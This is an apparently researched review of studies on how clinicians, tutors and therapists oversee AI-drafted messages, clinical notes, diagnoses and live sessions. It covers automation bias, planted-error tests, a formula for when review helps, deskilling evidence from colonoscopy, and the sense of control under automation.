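AI drafts save clinicians little time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that New York University researchers found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. But the software also drafted answers to the 80% of messages that got no reply, so there were four unneeded drafts for every reply sent. Glancing at each of those for five seconds would cancel the saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians often felt relieved of work, but measured savings were inconsistent and nearly all drafts needed editing.

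A larger study by Dartmouth researchers suggests why. They analysed 146,000 portal conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, and measured how closely AI replies matched what the doctors would write (Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). The AI's replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or wrong medical details. Such mistakes can take up doctors' time (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). Similarity to a doctor's reply is an imperfect measure, since two different replies can both be good, but a missing follow-up question is a real fault that is hard to spot.

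A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues suggests that, despite all this editing, clinicians do not always check the drafts closely. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted factual mistakes or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

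Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) also reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, which is seven to nine of the 20 doctors for each draft. But 13 to 15 doctors failed to correct each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text without correcting the error. Editing a draft therefore doesn't prove that a doctor checked it, since they can shorten a message and add a kind sentence without asking whether the advice is right.

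The simulation has obvious limits. The patients were not the doctors' own, and no doctors wrote unaided for comparison, although they too would have forgotten things. Real drafts may also contain fewer errors than four in 18, but that could make doctors less watchful rather than more. (Experiments with wrong diagnostic advice, in the next section, use larger groups and proper comparisons.)

### Scribes that draft the visit note

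An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service, where 100 clinicians used a scribe in 7,499 consultations. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 84% thought the scribe made them more efficient, though nobody timed their work, and 79% thought it improved consultations by letting them focus on the patient.

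Nearly half of those surveyed (47%) had seen the scribe invent information, and a fifth of that group saw it often. The inventions included medications, allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status. These details can affect later treatment, but they look ordinary in a note.

Memon and colleagues compared 21 of the scribe's drafts with the final notes and found that, on average, 58% of the wording matched. The paper's summary states that clinicians accepted 58% of outputs without modification, but the figure measures matching wording, so it is not comparable with LearnLM's 74.4%. Clinicians therefore rewrote the average note considerably. They had to add whatever they had not said aloud, such as a patient's earlier diagnoses or the precise findings of a scan that they had described to the patient in general terms.

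A senior clinician on the project team also scored 18 pairs of notes for quality. The scribe's unedited drafts averaged 37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' own notes. The drafts scored higher mainly on organisation and thoroughness, but were slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). This combination is a problem for reviewers, because they have little reason to check a tidy, detailed note closely.

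Reviewing a scribe's note also depends on memory. One doctor in the Australian trial found a long passage in a draft and couldn't remember whether the conversation had taken place. "I'm just trusting what it wrote down if I can't recall," the doctor said, adding that a full check could take as long as writing the note. Clinicians who approve each note straight after the visit can check it against their own memory of the conversation, but much of that memory has faded by the end of a long clinic.

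Review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Checking may work less well on notes from newer scribes, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, whereas an invented allergy does not. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. *For the record* also cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. For 20 patients a day, that is an hour and a half, which saves time only if writing the notes would have taken longer.

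Reviewing habits vary widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK general practitioners, including 141 who used scribes. Of these users, 44% found errors in 10–30% of their notes. About 41% corrected nearly every note, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. This last group may have a better product or patients with simpler problems, or they may be reading less carefully. Their correction rate is consistent with all of these explanations, which is the same difficulty as with the tutors' approvals.

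### Signing off a diagnosis from a chat

Google has tested approval for much more consequential drafts. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot called g-AMIE interviewed patients by text about their symptoms but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. A second AI component checked each message for such advice before the patient saw it. After the interview, g-AMIE drafted a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, plus a message to the patient.

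An experienced primary care doctor then opened these drafts on a screen that the team had designed with ten physicians. The transcript was on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The doctor could edit any part of the drafts, and then had to either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The doctor could do this hours after the interview, so nobody had to watch it live.

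Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. The overseeing doctors did not know who had done each interview. They approved the message, sometimes after edits, in 93.3% of cases for both g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and in 80% of cases for the early-career doctors. Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The time saved compared with an ordinary spoken visit could be quite different.

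Independent physicians were much less satisfied than the overseers. They judged the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in a smaller share of the two human groups' cases. When they judged a decision inappropriate, the most common reason was how the overseer had edited the notes. A hospital that looked only at the 93.3% figure would have concluded that the process was working well.

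The edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made it worse in 13. The chatbot's leading diagnosis was already correct in 81.7% of cases, according to an automated rating, so there were more correct diagnoses to make worse than wrong ones to fix. When the same kind of overseer edited the human clinicians' notes, which contained more wrong diagnoses, the edits tended to help. Some changes to g-AMIE's notes were valuable in other ways, such as adding that a patient needed more urgent care or removing an invented detail. Doctors also cut the AI's long justifications, and may have removed some useful alternatives in the process.

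Review helps most when the reviewer knows something that the AI doesn't, or is better at the task. LearnLM's tutors could tell when a teenager was losing patience, and the Australian clinicians knew what was in the patient's older records. The doctors overseeing g-AMIE had neither advantage, since everything they knew about the patient came from an interview that the AI had conducted. That interview covered only 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important. The doctors could use the full transcript to check the note against what the patient had typed, but it didn't contain answers to questions that g-AMIE never asked.

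The study also put the human clinicians at a disadvantage, because few of them normally interview patients by text while barred from giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

### Reviewing as a job

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed reviewers for a whole semester, whereas most studies of approval last a few weeks and measure the output. Eight tutors on a university statistics course each had to review at least five of the students' conversations with an AI learning assistant every week, alongside teaching and marking. The 159 students had 2,493 conversations, and tutors reviewing only the minimum would have read about a fifth of them.

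The workload was manageable, and the tutors could do the work in their own way. But they disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and, most of all, not knowing whether their comments changed anything. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In fact, the comments led to only one change in the assistant's instructions all semester, because the lecturer wanted to see how good they were before using them to change the assistant.

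In the ninth week, the researchers made that change and added five features to the tutors' screen. Two worked well. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, for example by length, made the work less monotonous. A page for sharing interesting conversations gave tutors, who had already been swapping anonymised chats privately, a sense of community. Tutors also liked getting comments on their own reviews and seeing the assistant's behaviour change, but both happened too rarely. A button for saving conversations and a way to message students made less difference, though one tutor used saved conversations to start discussions with colleagues.

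The new screen did not remove the doubt about impact, and it couldn't settle what the assistant should be doing. Tutors noticed that they were criticising a behaviour in one chat and asking for it in another, and they wanted a common standard to make the outcome fair. The paper argues convincingly that somebody in charge of the course, not the interface, has to decide how much help the assistant should give and take responsibility for that decision.

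Only eight statistics tutors took part, and they had the new features for about three weeks, so the study gives limited support for general claims. LearnLM's supervisors also read AI messages for weeks, but one came to feel disappointed when she got a chat without AI drafts. Her edits reached a student within seconds and she could see the reply, whereas the statistics tutors only read conversations that had already ended. Reviewing afterwards lets a few people cover a large system, but it removes the part of the work that the statistics tutors cared about most.

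### Keeping approval from becoming a reflex

None of these studies compared approval screens to see which led people to catch more errors, so the advice below is based more on reasoning than on direct evidence.

The simplest precaution is to make approval require some work. FeedbackWriter does this with empty boxes that the teaching assistant must fill, so one who ignores an essay sends nothing. The trial compared the whole tool with unaided marking, so the effect of the boxes alone is unknown, and filling them takes time. The extra time makes sense for an essay comment or a diagnosis, but it would be excessive for a chat message such as "Nearly! What's 2x − 10x?", where the tutor can correct a slip in the next line.

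Evidence should be next to the claim it supports. FeedbackWriter highlights the sentences behind each judgement and lets the marker reverse the judgement with a checkbox. Google's screen puts the transcript beside the note. Both make it quicker to check what the AI has written, but neither does much to reveal what it has left out. Omissions were a weakness of the portal replies, the scribes' notes and g-AMIE's interviews. Professionals could write a short list of what each kind of document should contain, which would at least prompt reviewers to look for gaps. For a portal reply, reviewers might check whether the patient needs an appointment and whether the draft should have included a question for the patient.

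Fewer drafts would also help. Software that drafts replies only to messages that need one would have spared the New York clinicians four out of five drafts. The LearnLM role-play set workloads by how many cases a reviewer could get through, and managers should be wary of doing the same.

Finally, an organisation can measure its reviewers' attention by planting errors in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and withdrawing any that reviewers approve before they are sent. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors they miss. If they catch a share c of the planted errors and find k real ones, the total number of real errors is about k / c. LearnLM's tutors found five. If they had caught only a third of the errors, like the doctors in the simulation, there would have been about 15 in total, and ten would have reached students. Fifteen errors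 would still be only 0.4% of the drafts. The estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers should also know that the tests take place, because discovering one unannounced may damage their trust in their employer more than the estimate justifies.

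## Whether professionals notice the AI's mistakes

A hospital or school can plant errors in drafts to learn what share of the AI's mistakes its reviewers catch. Whether oversight works also depends on how often reviewers change things that were right. The doctors who oversaw g-AMIE improved four diagnoses with their edits and made 13 worse.

### Two standards for successful oversight

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two ways to define successful oversight. It might mean that the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, or that they are at least as accurate as the person working without the AI.

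The same arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those with only their usual resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The doctors did no worse for having the AI, but the pair did far worse than the AI alone. (Somebody still had to examine the patients and write up the cases that GPT-4 solved so well.)

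The right standard for judging a clinician working with AI depends on the alternative. A clinic whose doctors would otherwise work alone needs to know that the AI doesn't make them worse, while a screening service considering letting software read scans by itself needs to know whether a human reader would add anything.

### How much a reviewer has to catch

For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a scan is normal, three numbers determine how well the pair does. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. Then

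joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The first term counts the right answers that the person leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones that the person puts right. (When there are more than two possible answers, c should include only the errors that the person replaces with the right answer.) The pair beats the AI alone when the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, so when (1 − a)c > af, which is the same as

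c / f > a / (1 − a).

If the AI is 90% accurate, the right-hand side is 9, so the person helps only if c is more than nine times f. Suppose an AI marks 27 of 30 short answers in a class test correctly. If a teacher corrects two of the three mistakes but also overturns two correct marks, there are still three wrong marks.

If an AI is 90% accurate, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors and overrides 5% of its right answers raises accuracy to 91.5%. If the reviewer instead overrides 10% of the right answers, accuracy falls to 87%, which is worse than the AI alone. Tests with planted errors can't distinguish these two reviewers, because they measure only the share of errors corrected. Estimating the share of right answers overridden requires checking what reviewers did with correct outputs. Reviewers can do poorly on both measures in practice. Doctors missed two thirds of the errors planted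 in drafted messages, and Penda's officers often did not follow sound red alerts.

The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its results. At 98% accuracy, review helps only if the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects is more than 49 times the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Few reviewers will manage this unless they hardly ever intervene. The main reason to keep a reviewer at that level is that the system's accuracy may fall.

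### An AI that got worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether people notice when an AI becomes less accurate. They asked 48 participants to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, which they described as 96% accurate in validation. But they had edited the AI's answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed pictures of the sound that came from different recordings, as a further clue that something was wrong.

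Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a design called cognitive forcing. They could then change their answer.

The participants' final answers were 81% accurate in the first block and 58% accurate in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI. From the second block onwards they did better than the AI, but worse than the unaided first answers of those who judged before seeing its advice. These unaided answers didn't get significantly less accurate over the 40 recordings, which makes it unlikely that tiredness or harder recordings caused the fall in the accuracy of the final answers.

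In the first block, the AI made one mistake and joint accuracy was 81%. By the formula, participants must have overridden about 10% of its right answers if nobody corrected the mistake, or about 21% if everyone did. They were therefore overriding the AI too often when it was most accurate. In the last block, all of its answers were wrong, so joint accuracy equals c, and participants corrected 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Anyone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer every time.

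Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the declining reliability unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI, and those who judged first became less sure of their unaided answers even though these were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt what they heard.

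The decline is also hard to notice because a listener who isn't told the right answers can only go by how often they disagree with the AI. Suppose the listener is right 75% of the time, regardless of whether the AI is right. On average, they would disagree with it on three of the first ten recordings, 4.5 of the next ten, and five of the ten after that. Few people would notice that increase, and those who did couldn't tell whether they or the AI were at fault. The signal would be strong only in the last block, with 7.5 disagreements. A hospital that pooled 1,000 cases from each block would see disagreements rise from 300 in the first to 450 in the second, which is much harder to miss. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction.

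The paper calls its participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no difference to the results, though 11 people are too few to settle that. The AI also failed abruptly, within 40 recordings, and the blocks always came in the same order. A slower fault would give a doctor less to notice on any one day. But a doctor on a ward would also have the patient's symptoms and other tests, and would often learn the true diagnosis later. The 12.5% figure is a reason to be wary of relying on vigilance, but not an estimate of how many doctors would notice a fault in practice.

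### Wrong advice on scans and written cases

Earlier experiments kept the AI's reliability steady and looked at what people did with individual mistakes. The best known is the one by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer on a standard scale called BI-RADS, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

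| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Of the supposed AI's 40 later suggestions, 28 (70%) were right. By the formula, the inexperienced radiologists would have been about 62% accurate overall and the very experienced ones about 71%, so only the most experienced group would have been more accurate than the AI, by about one percentage point.

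Hospitals would be unlikely to buy software that was wrong on 30% of mammograms, and the study's readings had no consequences for patients. With a more accurate system, the benefit of correct advice can easily outweigh the harm of wrong advice. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez also reviews, 105,934 women had their screening mammograms read either with AI support or by two human readers, the standard method. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Some of the Swedish radiologists may well have made mistakes by following the AI's advice, but overall the readers with AI found more of the cancers.

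People can also miss problems because the AI did not flag them. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it is one of the few experiments that directly measure errors of omission.

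Experts seem to resist some kinds of wrong advice better than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI sometimes marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. This conflicts with the mammography result, where experts were misled too.

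One explanation is that the aneurysm software marked a particular spot, so an expert could look there and recognise a normal artery. A suspicion rating for a whole mammogram gives the reader nothing so specific to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The aneurysm figures for each level of experience come from only 30 readings, so chance could also explain part of the contrast.

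Advice from language models is even harder to check, because a doctor has to redo much of the reasoning to test a diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors with sound advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

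The trial compared faulty advice with sound advice, so it measured the harm from the errors but can't show whether the doctors would have been better off without ChatGPT. Human advice might have misled them just as much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

That result gives some reason to expect the same weakness in teachers who mark work or give feedback with AI, though this is an extrapolation. The drafts in the LearnLM trial contained no planted errors, so the trial provides neither c nor f for tutors. The medical studies suggest that the kind of marking will matter. A teacher can check a mark for a sum almost at once, whereas a proposed grade for an essay resembles a suspicion rating for a whole mammogram. A school could test its teachers by giving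 them essays with some grades deliberately wrong and others right, then counting the wrong grades they accept and the right ones they reject.

### Judging first

Cognitive forcing, which has professionals form an opinion before they see the AI's answer, didn't help in the heart-sound experiment. In the last block, participants who judged first had a final accuracy of 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, a rough 95% interval for that gap runs from −2 to 27 points. The result is weak evidence that forcing does harm, but it doesn't support the claim that forcing protects people from a failing AI.

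*From Tool to Teammate* also found little difference between giving the AI's opinion first and having clinicians give theirs first. In this randomised trial, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised GPT that commented on where its assessment agreed and disagreed with theirs. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, and the difference wasn't significant. Both groups beat clinicians with traditional resources (75%), while the AI alone scored 90%. The AI's advice was mostly good, so there were few errors that going first could have helped clinicians catch.

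A first judgement may fail to help because the hardest part of the decision is working out who is wrong when the AI disagrees, and having already committed to an answer doesn't help with that. It may even have hurt in the heart-sound experiment, where participants who judged first saw every disagreement plainly and may have taken each one as evidence that they were wrong.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they changed their mammogram ratings, or their confidence in them, after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, which is a good reason, but sometimes they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, whose agreement had reassured them without making them look again.

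Judging first still has benefits that an accuracy score doesn't measure. It keeps professionals in practice and leaves a record of what they thought before they saw the AI's answer. A hospital could use that record and the eventual diagnoses to check whether its doctors do worse with the AI than without it. Making every judgement twice takes time, so a hospital might ask for a first judgement on only a random sample of cases.

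### Showing when the AI is unsure

Showing the AI's uncertainty can direct attention to the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. The formula shows why this could help even if people get no better at judging. Suppose the reviewer who corrects 60% of errors but overrides 10% of right answers works with a 90% accurate AI. The AI handles 1,000 cases and flags 200 as uncertain, including 60 of its 100 errors.

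| | Flagged as uncertain | Not flagged | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| AI errors | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Right answers spoiled | 14 | 76 | 90 |
| Net change in right answers | +22 | −52 | −30 |

Accuracy drops to 87% if the reviewer considers every case, but rises to 92.2% if the same person reviews only the flagged cases. The 40 unflagged errors then go unreviewed, which may be unacceptable if some of them are dangerous. The calculation also depends on the flags tracking the AI's errors.

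*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali et al., 2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light was based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

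In the heart-sound experiment, participants knew only the AI's general accuracy, which was misleading and may have discouraged them from questioning the AI. The doctors in Qazi's trial also saw a traffic light for each case, which they could use to decide which recommendations to doubt. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

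Planted errors may also make this method look more effective than it is. Three other models should easily spot a mistake a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they might miss one that ChatGPT made itself, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes. The traffic light would then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. A trial with naturally occurring errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

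### Explanations and training

Explanations meant to help people check an AI's reasoning have had mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A persuasive explanation of this kind makes people more willing to accept an answer without helping them tell whether it is right, which lowers both f and c in the formula.

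An explanation is more useful when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. A mark on a scan or a link to the relevant test result lets a doctor look at the evidence directly, while a fluent paragraph arguing for a diagnosis mostly adds to the doctor's reading.

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals and schools to arrange. All 44 doctors in the 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial does show that a 20-hour course isn't enough to eliminate the problem. In an interview with RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch also recommended showing probabilities, teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for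 their own decisions.

### Losing the skill to oversee

All of these remedies depend on the professional being able to recognise a mistake when they look properly. That ability may weaken if they leave the looking to AI for years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

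According to the formula, a reviewer who overrides 5% of a 90% accurate AI's right answers has to correct more than 45% of its errors to improve overall accuracy. If the share of errors the reviewer corrects drifts from 60% to 40%, the review starts to lower accuracy, even though nothing looks different from day to day.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those on AI-off days in the three months after, excluding each centre's first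 100 procedures after the change.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The most serious objection, however, is that the patients were not the same before and after. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the result hardly changed, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the two groups probably remained.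 She also notes that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find.

The colonoscopies with AI add to this doubt. In the later months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

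Budzyń and colleagues also raise regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It could explain why detection rates fell the most at the two centres where they were initially highest. It explains the overall result less well, because rates fell at all four centres.

Even if the fall was real, three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, so a change of habit seems more plausible. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when polyp-detection software was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. Such a habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, but the study didn't follow the doctors long enough to find out.

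Later evidence is more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues with three years of follow-up and more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Unaided detection didn't decline after the software arrived. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, while those with lower rates neither improved nor got worse. But this was a single centre, and the team included developers of the software. (The editorial says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, because all the doctors in that study were experienced.)

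*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a prospective Norwegian trial that measured how often doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, calls the studies of skill loss inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial, probably the Norwegian one, that found neither improvement nor decline. Overall, the evidence doesn't establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy, though one worrying result has no settled explanation.

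Trainees may be at greater risk because they could fail to acquire the skill in the first place. Neither the Polish study nor Okumura's included beginners. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) fears that junior psychologists who start from the AI's diagnosis may never learn to form their own. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's main evidence of skill loss is the Polish colonoscopy study, and spotting polyps has little in common with understanding a client.

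Some doctors doubt that lost skills matter much. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, similarly prefer the term "skill reallocation", since doctors who search less for polyps may spend the attention on something more useful.

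This argument is good for skills that nobody needs any more, but less convincing for a professional whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because catching them requires the skill that the AI replaces. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this and call reallocation unsafe where hospitals don't preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

Skill loss would also make oversight look better than it is. One of the two standards compares a professional using AI with an unaided professional, and it becomes easier to meet as unaided performance declines. In the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided colonoscopies from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced. A hospital that plans to introduce such a system should therefore measure its doctors' unaided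 performance first.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of practice with the AI switched off. Practice on real patients has a cost. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, so a patient who happens to come on an AI-off day may leave with an adenoma that the software would have found. Simulated cases avoid that cost, and a hospital can plant AI errors among them.

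## The adult's agency in lessons and therapy sessions

A therapist working with a child is less free to stop and think than a doctor practising on simulated cases or a radiologist with a draft report. If she looks at a tablet for five seconds to decide whether a robot should praise the child, the child may take the silence to mean that the answer was wrong. Late praise may reward whatever the child is doing by then. She also can't take back words that the child has already heard.

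During a live session, the adult can't approve every action the AI takes without disrupting the interaction. Letting the AI speak for the adult avoids the delay, but it may sideline the adult. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* describes a pilot in which an animal-like robot sat between a parent and a neurodivergent child while they built LEGO under a time limit. When the pair showed signs of stress, the robot started a calming exercise that the parent would otherwise have had to start.

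Some of these exercises left the parent in the leading role, with the robot encouraging the parent to praise the child's progress and suggesting how to do it. When the child lost focus, however, the robot spoke to the child directly. In the exercise on physical comfort, it encouraged the parent to touch the child gently but invited the child to stroke the robot. If stroking the robot calms the child, the parent gets less practice at comforting the child. The researchers, not the parent, could trigger the robot remotely, so the parent wasn't the supervisor in this version of supervised autonomy. Only two families took part, so the pilot is more useful for illustrating how a robot can displace a parent than for estimating how often this happens.

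### Felt control and actual control

Actual control is what the adult can change or stop, and how quickly. Felt control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is the experience of causing events through one's own actions. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* links this feeling to motivation and to how people assign responsibility, so the feeling matters even when it is mistaken.

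*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) measured how people's sense of control changes with the level of automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated plane. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the plane needed a new heading. The computer always detected the conflict, but how much of the remaining work it did varied.

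| Setting | Choosing the heading | Dialling it in | Pressing the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each person did nine trials at each setting and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The experiment also measured agency indirectly, using an effect called intentional binding. People usually perceive the gap between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement. After every trial, participants estimated the time between pressing the button and seeing whether the conflict was resolved, which was actually 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. A longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

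On both measures, people felt less control with each step up in automation. Setting 3 is the most relevant to assistive AI because it amounts to an approval button. People pressed the same button in the first three settings, so the difference between those settings must come from what they did before pressing it. Pressing the button also added to their sense of control, since they felt more control at setting 3 than when they only watched.

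The indirect measure showed no clear effect of automation at the shortest delay. Setting 4 had no button press, so participants judged the gap between a light and a sound instead, which makes the step to that setting harder to interpret. Berberian and colleagues report that the two measures were closely related (an average correlation of −0.84), but each person's correlation rests on only four points, and any two measures that move steadily with automation would correlate strongly. Participants also caused less of the manoeuvre at higher settings, so their lower ratings may reflect an accurate judgment of their contribution as much as a feeling of less control. The experiment didn't test whether people who feel more in control perform better, which Berberian and colleagues left for later work.

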